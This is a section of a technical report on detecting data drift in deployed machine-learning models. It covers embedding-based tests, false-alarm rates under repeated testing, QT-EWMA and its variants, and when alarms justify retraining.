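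Text and images have no natural columns to bin, so recent monitors mostly work on embeddings. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested three libraries on others: Alibi Detect and NannyML, which compare whole windows of images, and PyTorch-OOD, which scores each image separately. The accuracy of their smallest network fell from 98% to 84% on one of the new collections. On that collection, Alibi Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, which compares cumulative distributions, detected most of the drift with windows of 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance needed larger windows, as expected for a histogram-based distance with so few points. The study reports alarms only for windows with drift and gives no false positive rates, so a high detection rate may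 partly reflect a low threshold.

Nearest neighbours offer another way to avoid bins. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) pools the two samples and counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour is also a reference point. With 2,000 reference and 200 current points, the expected count without drift is 2,000 × 1,999 / 2,199, or about 1,818, and drift tends to raise it. The test is designed for samples of very different sizes, and the paper uses it to detect a language model's invented answers by comparing the model's internal representations of the prompt with those of the response. It was competitive with kernel tests but, like MMD, it relies on distances, which become less informative as the number of independent features grows.

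*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each recording separately and alerts a user when its embedding falls outside the regions occupied by the training recordings. Many alerts came from genuine speech recorded under new conditions, so an unfamiliar embedding was not a reliable sign of a fake.

A fixed test on embeddings divides its sensitivity among many possible directions of change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns the direction from earlier points in the stream. At each step, it selects a score that should be higher after the suspected change, then compares the next point's score with the average over a separate calibration set. Because the monitor selects the score before processing the next point,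 it can keep adapting without the bias that comes from drawing bins around the data being tested. On three real datasets, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes, adaptive monitors detected drift sooner than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

In one version, a language model proposes concepts in plain words and the monitor tracks how well new points match them. This version was the fastest when only a few recognisable things had changed. A concept with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an image is blurry, gives a two-bin histogram whose counts directly show what changed.

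## Repeated testing on a live stream and what an alarm shows

The thresholds described so far control the false positive rate of a single comparison, but a monitor may run the test every hour. With a 5% false positive rate, the test gives a false alarm about once in every twenty runs when there is no drift. On a live stream, the user must also decide which points to compare, how often to compare them, and how many false alarms to accept over months of use.

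### Batches, windows and the reference sample

With separate batches and sliding windows alike, a small n gives little power and a large n delays detection.

The table shows this for batches, with five equally probable bins and a reference sample so large that its error is negligible. One normally distributed feature shifts at the start of a batch. For each batch size, α is set so that a false alarm occurs once every 10,000 points on average. The average delay is then the batch size divided by the power.

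| Batch size | α | Power, shift of 0.25 standard deviations | Average delay, same shift | Average delay, shift of 1 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 900 points | 50 points |
| 200 | 2% | 65% | 310 points | 200 points |
| 800 | 8% | over 99% | 800 points | 800 points |

Tests on batches of 50 detect the large shift at once but usually miss the small one, while tests on batches of 800 detect both, but only after 800 points. A test on a sliding window can detect a large shift before new points fill the window, though *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* notes that the window's size still delays detection. One can run a short and a long window together and divide α between them.

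A reference sample that moves with the stream can miss slow drift. Suppose the feature's mean rises by 0.02 standard deviations with every batch of 200 points. A test that compares each batch with the one before it raises an alarm 5.2% of the time at α = 0.05, hardly more often than without drift. The alarm rate is still this low after fifty batches, when the mean has moved by a whole standard deviation. A fixed reference sample of 2,000 points would detect the drift about three quarters of the time by the thirteenth batch.

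A fixed reference, by contrast, causes alarms on nearly every batch after a lasting but harmless change, until somebody replaces the reference. A moving reference makes sense if only sudden changes matter. For a model that nobody retrains, the training-time data should remain the main reference, because the monitor is supposed to find slow drift away from those data.

### How false alarms add up

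If batches are independent and each has probability α of a false alarm, the first false alarm comes after 1/α batches on average. The average run length, ARL0, is therefore

ARL0 = n/α

With 64 points per batch and α = 0.05, a monitor on an unchanged stream runs for an average of 20 batches, or 1,280 points, before its first false alarm. About half of such monitors have a false alarm within the first 14 batches, and the average is higher because a few run much longer. A team that tests once a day and accepts an average of one false alarm a year needs α = 1/365, which raises the chi-square threshold for five bins from 9.49 to about 16.2.

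QuantTree's thresholds hold the false positive rate at α only on average over possible reference samples. Frittoli and colleagues prove that ARL0 is then at least n/α, rather than exactly n/α. Suppose half of all reference samples give a false positive rate of 1% and the other half give 9%. The average rate is 5%, but the average run before a false alarm is (100 + 11)/2, or about 56 batches, instead of 20. A user whose reference sample gives the 9% rate still gets a false alarm about every 11 batches on average.

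*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of daily checks on census records with 14 features and no drift, repeating the simulation five times for each batch size. One of the detectors was the population stability index (PSI) with ten bins and the usual cut-off of 0.2. The last row of the table gives the number of alarms that the chi-square approximation predicts, assuming a large reference sample, independent features, and an alarm whenever any of the 14 features exceeds the cut-off.

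| Points per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with an alarm, out of 30 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Predicted days | 30 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The approximation is far too optimistic between 100 and 200 points. Several features are categories or repeat the same value in most records, so some bins probably hold very few records, and an empty or nearly empty bin can add a lot to the PSI. Singh's advice to use the PSI only above about 200 points fits this dataset, but the safe minimum depends on the smallest bin.

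Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for the KS test and two kernel tests, but the detailed results do not support this. The counts are identical with and without the correction at every batch size. For the KS test, the software may have applied a correction in both cases, as Alibi Detect does by default.

Some monitors wait for several alarms before they notify anyone. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) describes rules of this kind, which count how many of the most recent tests crossed a limit. With independent batches and α = 0.05, two alarms in a row occur by chance once in 420 batches on average. But requiring two alarms in a row also delays the detection of real drift. For the quarter-standard-deviation shift with 2,000 reference and 200 current points, detection takes 3.2 batches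 on average. A single test with a threshold strict enough for the same ARL0 takes 3.1, so the two-alarm rule has no advantage here.

### Overlapping windows

The simple formula doesn't hold for a sliding window because consecutive tests use almost the same points. A window of 100 points shares 99 of them with the next window, so if the first statistic is below the threshold, the second probably is too.

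In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) ran a KS test at each step on normally distributed data without drift, with α set to 1/1,000. If the tests were independent, there would be a false alarm every 1,000 points on average. With 3,000 reference points, the false alarms were on average 11 times as far apart for a window of 100 points and 72 times as far apart for a window of 500.

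These monitors raised fewer false alarms than their users would have expected, which means that the threshold was too strict and reduced their power. However, overlapping windows raise more false alarms than separate batches. With the same α, batches of 100 points would have run for about 100,000 points on average before a false alarm, while the sliding window ran for about 11,000. In general, a sliding window of n points has an average run length between 1/α and n/α. With n = 500, the upper limit is 500 times the lower one, so these limits are of little help in choosing a threshold.

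One has to simulate the whole sequence of tests instead. Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) do this in *Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates*, using a threshold that changes over time to keep the chance of a false alarm the same at every step. The simulation is easy for a histogram because it needs only random bin numbers.

### Points that depend on one another

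Correlation between the points themselves does more damage, because it raises the false positive rate of each test. Suppose that each point falls in the same bin as the one before it with probability ρ and is otherwise a fresh draw. Every bin still has its usual probability, but the variance of its count grows by a factor of about

(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

X² grows by the same factor on average. For five bins, batches of 64 and a nominal α of 0.05, the results are:

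| ρ | Variance factor | False positive rate | ARL0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1,280 points |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17% | 370 points |
| 0.5 | 3 | 52% | 120 points |

Even weak dependence between data points makes false alarms several times as frequent. If the same customer or patient appears repeatedly, one can keep one record per person. For a sensor, one can keep every fourth or fifth reading, or fit a model that predicts each reading from the previous ones and monitor its errors. Frittoli and colleagues assume that such preprocessing has already made the points independent. One can also set the threshold from past stretches of the stream known to be free of drift, as Pullu and colleagues did for their fast kernel test. This accounts for the dependence without modeling it, but it needs many past batches.

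Regular cycles in the data cause a different problem. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a model that classifies photographs of animals taken by day and by night. If the reference sample contains both, every window of night-time images differs from it, and a test for equality raises an alarm every night. The alarm is useless because the model was trained on such images, and it can also hide a real fault that begins after dark.

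They recommend letting the user name a context, such as the time of day, and testing only for differences that the context does not explain. Their method uses kernels, but a histogram can do something similar. The user makes one table for day and another for night, computes X² for each, and adds the two statistics and their degrees of freedom. With five bins in each table, the sum has 8 degrees of freedom. The test then responds to a change among the night-time images but not to a change in their share of the stream. Each table needs adequate counts, so this works for a few contexts but not for every hour of the year.

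### QT-EWMA

A batch test discards all earlier evidence each time it starts again. Frittoli, Carrera and Boracchi, in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams Controlling False Alarms*, proposed QT-EWMA to avoid this. It keeps an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) of how often points fall in each bin of a QuantTree, and it tests after every point. It works as follows:

1. Build a QuantTree with K bins from the N reference points, and compute the expected probability π_k of each bin. For equal bins, this is almost exactly 1/K.
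2. Start a running frequency Z_k for each bin at π_k.
3. When a point arrives, set y_k to 1 for its bin and to 0 for all the others. Replace each Z_k with (1 − γ)·Z_k + γ·y_k.
4. Compute T = Σ (Z_k − π_k)² / π_k.
5. Raise an alarm if T exceeds the threshold for that moment, h_t. Otherwise wait for the next point.

The weight γ determines how quickly older points lose influence on the running frequencies. The papers call it λ, but this report uses λ for the noncentrality parameter. With 32 equal bins and γ = 0.05, a point that lands in a bin with a running frequency of 0.031 raises that frequency to 0.080 and lowers those of the other 31 bins by 5%. After 14 more points, the effect of that point has fallen by about half. In the long run, the frequencies fluctuate as much as ordinary proportions from a sample of (2 − γ)/γ = 39 points.

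T has the form of Pearson's statistic divided by the sample size. Without drift, its average settles at about 31/39, or 0.79, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in one feature can raise that average by at most 0.06, however long it lasts, so QT-EWMA would detect it slowly. Reducing γ is equivalent to lengthening the window. A γ of 0.01 would give a memory of 199 points and reduce the standard deviation of T to 0.04, but T would react more slowly to large changes.

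### Thresholds for a chosen run length

The user chooses ARL0, and the thresholds make the probability of a false alarm at each point exactly α = 1/ARL0, given no earlier alarm. Because QuantTree's counts do not depend on the distribution of the data, thresholds from one simulation work for every stream with the same N, K and γ.

In the original version, Frittoli and colleagues generated a million reference samples of 4,096 points, each followed by 5,000 points without drift. The first threshold was the value of T that a fraction α of the sequences exceeded after one point. They removed those sequences, set the second threshold at the value that a fraction α of the rest exceeded after two points, and repeated this for each later point. They then fitted a smooth curve to the 5,000 thresholds to extend them to later times. A later version drew the bin probabilities directly from the Dirichlet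 distribution, which cut the running time by 25%.

With a constant α, the probability of a false alarm by time t is 1 − (1 − α)^t:

| Target ARL0 | False alarm within 300 points | Within 500 points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 9.5% |

A quarter of monitors with an ARL0 of 1,000 raise a false alarm within 300 points. On a stream with thousands of points a day, even an ARL0 of 20,000, the largest for which the team published thresholds, means several false alarms a month.

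In the experiments, QT-EWMA came close to these rates and to the target ARL0. The tests used Gaussian data with up to 64 features, seven real datasets and the INSECTS data, with 5,000 streams for each target. QuantTree, applied to batches of 32 points, ran longer on average before a false alarm than the target, as the inequality implies. Scan-B, a kernel detector, missed the higher targets because its threshold relies on an approximation that is inaccurate for its window size.

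Detection delay was measured on 1,000 streams with a change inserted after 300 points, excluding streams that had already raised a false alarm. With four Gaussian features and a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2, all five detectors had average delays of roughly 30 to 90 points, and QT-EWMA was the fastest. With 32 features, the slowest detectors needed well over a thousand points, and Scan-B was faster than QT-EWMA. On the seven real datasets, QT-EWMA was the fastest on average, and on the INSECTS data it was about level with Scan-B. QT-EWMA was consistently faster than QuantTree applied in batches, which supports the case for accumulating evidence.

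Frittoli and colleagues also varied the number of bins from 2 to 512 on Gaussian data with 4, 16 and 64 features. They got the best results with 16 and 32 bins. Those counts are higher than the three to five bins that suit a shift in one known feature, because the changes here rotated and moved the data in random directions. Increasing the reference sample from 512 to 1,024 points helped substantially, but larger samples made little further difference.

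### Updating the reference during monitoring

After a model has been retrained, there may be only a hundred points of the new kind to use as a reference. QT-EWMA-update starts with these and improves its estimates of the bin probabilities as more points arrive. The boundaries stay where they are. After point t, the new estimate is

π_k ← (1 − ω)·π_k + ω·y_k, with ω = 1/(β(N + t))

With β = 1, this is close to the ordinary average of all points so far. The team used β = 5, which gives new points less influence, so that an undetected change alters the estimates more slowly. For example, if there are 64 reference points and the distribution changes after 1,000 more, the formula gives estimates that have moved 12% of the way to the new distribution after another 1,000 points with β = 5, and 28% with β = 2.

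In an experiment on one feature, the updating version was better than the ordinary one at detecting a change just after it happened, especially with 64 reference points. As more points arrived, the ordinary version steadily improved and the updating version got worse. With 256 reference points, updating helped only marginally. The team therefore suggests stopping the updates once the reference and the stream together have supplied enough points, for example 512 or 1,024, which is sound advice for any monitor with a moving reference.

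### The Kernel QuantTree version

Nogara Notarianni and colleagues built KQT-EWMA by replacing the QuantTree in QT-EWMA with a Kernel QuantTree and keeping everything else, including the thresholds. They used 32 bins, γ = 0.05 and usually 4,096 reference points. On Gaussian data with one cluster, KQT-EWMA had less than half the detection delay of QT-EWMA, and its advantage grew with two or three clusters. On five real datasets with 5 to 28 features, the weighted Mahalanobis version of KQT-EWMA halved the delay. On the INSECTS data, with 33 features, the two detectors were about equally fast.

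KQT-EWMA detects changes faster but controls false alarms less well in many dimensions. On two real datasets with 48 and 50 features, it missed the target ARL0 with either Mahalanobis distance, and on Gaussian data the plain version of the distance also failed with 64 features. With four features, 256 reference points were too few to meet the target, but 1,024 were enough. The same misfit raised Kernel QuantTree's false positive rate in batch testing. Online monitoring uses a much smaller α at each point, and a given misfit increases a small false alarm probability by a larger factor than a large one.

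The weighted version is the better choice for up to about 30 features if there are thousands of reference points. Otherwise, QT-EWMA is safer, and it needs far less computation.

Methods based on betting give a stronger guarantee than ARL0, which allows false alarms to recur at a steady rate. They limit the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, found that such a monitor raised no false alarms in simulated streams but took about 20% longer to detect changes than repeated ordinary tests. The guarantee applies only until the first alarm, so a user who restarts the monitor has to divide the permitted error among all future restarts as well.

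### How an alarm relates to accuracy

If the points are independent and the threshold is right, an alarm is evidence that the probabilities of some bins have changed. The model's accuracy may have fallen, stayed the same or risen. In the chi-square example, for instance, the shares of the five bins moved from 20% each to 26%, 22.5%, 20%, 17.5% and 14%. Suppose the model's accuracy on labelled reference data is 95%, 93%, 90%, 85% and 80% in those bins. If the accuracy within each bin has not changed, overall accuracy rises from 88.6% to 89.7%. With the five accuracies in the opposite order, it falls to 87.5%, although X² is the same.

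Accuracy can also fall without an alarm, because a change in p(y | X) alone or a change within bins doesn't affect the counts. Frittoli and colleagues give changes within bins as a reason the kernel test was faster on some of their data.

Oda's experiment shows both errors. It used simulated streams of 20,000 points, each with a change halfway through, and ran each kind of stream ten times. A detector that looked only at the features found every change in p(X) within about 1,000 points but missed every change in p(y | X). The table gives the model's accuracy under two policies. For the first two streams, a different detector, which used labels as well as features, triggered the retraining.

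| What changed | Accuracy without retraining | Accuracy with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| p(y given X), SEA stream | 0.867 | 0.917 |
| p(y given X), STAGGER stream | 0.604 | 0.862 |
| p(X) only | 0.894 | 0.896 |

In the last row, retraining used 2,000 labels to gain 0.002. That stream was designed to keep the old model correct, so the result shows that retraining can gain very little but doesn't measure how often this happens.

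*Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) reports that Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) found drift increased models' losses only marginally on the real-world datasets they tested. Real drift was more harmful than virtual drift on synthetic datasets, but not on the real-world ones. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* (2022) found that virtual drift significantly reduced accuracy for almost every combination of model and dataset. But it created the drift by dividing the feature space with a random tree, which probably put much of the new data where the models had seen few examples.

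That difference may explain much of the disagreement. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) separates virtual drift that concentrates the data in part of the old feature space from virtual drift that expands into new regions. When the data concentrates, the model has already learned from similar inputs, so its past accuracy on them is a reasonable guide, but it has no past accuracy in new regions. A histogram doesn't separate the two cases well, because its outer bins usually extend to infinity and contain both familiar and entirely new points.

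Feature drift is therefore a reason to measure a model's accuracy, but a poor substitute for doing so. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) tests directly for a change in the model's error, which requires labels. For cases where labels arrive late, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) treats feature monitoring as evidence of whether the data are still representative, not of whether the model is still reliable.

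### The cost of reacting to every alarm

If a drift alarm automatically triggers retraining, each false alarm leads to needless retraining. In *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025), the best standard test on one dataset was a Cramér–von Mises test on the features. It detected 8 of 10 drifts but also raised an alarm in 10 of 20 cases without drift. The study's own method detected 9 drifts with one false alarm.

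Retraining can also make a model worse. Vaquet and Hinder simulated 500 short streams of each of four types, with one sudden change in p(y | X) per stream. Three kinds of model learned continuously and restarted from scratch after each alarm. In 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, error was higher in streams with more false alarms, and in two it was lower. Even correct alarms could do harm when the drift was mild. On the SEA streams, models that kept learning did about as well as models reset at exactly the right moment. On the Sine streams, where the labels flipped, resetting clearly helped.

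The detectors in that study normally track a model's errors, and the streams were only 1,000 points long, so a reset model had little time to recover. The harm may therefore differ in size for a large model that a team retrains once a month, but the team would still risk throwing away useful data.

A single change can also trigger many alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts the first alarm within a set time after a change as the detection and later alarms within that time as repeats. A team should likewise avoid retraining again each time a window that still contains the same change triggers an alarm.

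### Checks before retraining

These checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Look for a fault in the data. Find the bins with the largest residuals and see which features they have in common. A changed unit, a missing column or a duplicated file needs a repair, and a model retrained on faulty data will learn the fault.
2. Test a fresh batch that shares no points with the first. If the alarm was false, an independent batch repeats it only with probability α. A window that overlaps the first one provides much weaker confirmation.
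3. Compare the current data with the same season, weekday or hour in the past, if the reference sample covers it.
4. Measure the size of the change and estimate its effect on accuracy from the accuracy in each bin, as in the five-bin calculation. Inputs unlike any in the training data need separate attention, because the estimate does not apply to them.
5. Label a random sample of current points. If the model used to be right 90% of the time, about 70 labels are enough to detect a fall to 80% with a power of 80% at a one-sided α of 0.05. A fall to 85% takes about 250.
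6. Train the new model alongside the old one and compare them on recent labelled points that neither has seen. Replace the old model only if the new one is better.

Oda recommends retraining when p(y | X) has changed, reweighting or recalibrating when only p(X) has, and collecting new data when the old and new inputs hardly overlap. After a change in p(X) alone, the old training data are still valid and normally worth keeping. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* found that training on data from before and after a change in p(y | X) did worse than training without drift. The results for a change in p(X) were mostly inconclusive.

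If the team accepts the new data as normal, it should draw a new reference sample from data collected after the change and compute new thresholds for that sample's size. If it keeps the old reference, the alarms will continue and people will learn to ignore them.

The fifth check is also worth doing on a schedule, even without an alarm. Seventy labels a month would reveal most large falls in accuracy, including those no feature monitor can detect.
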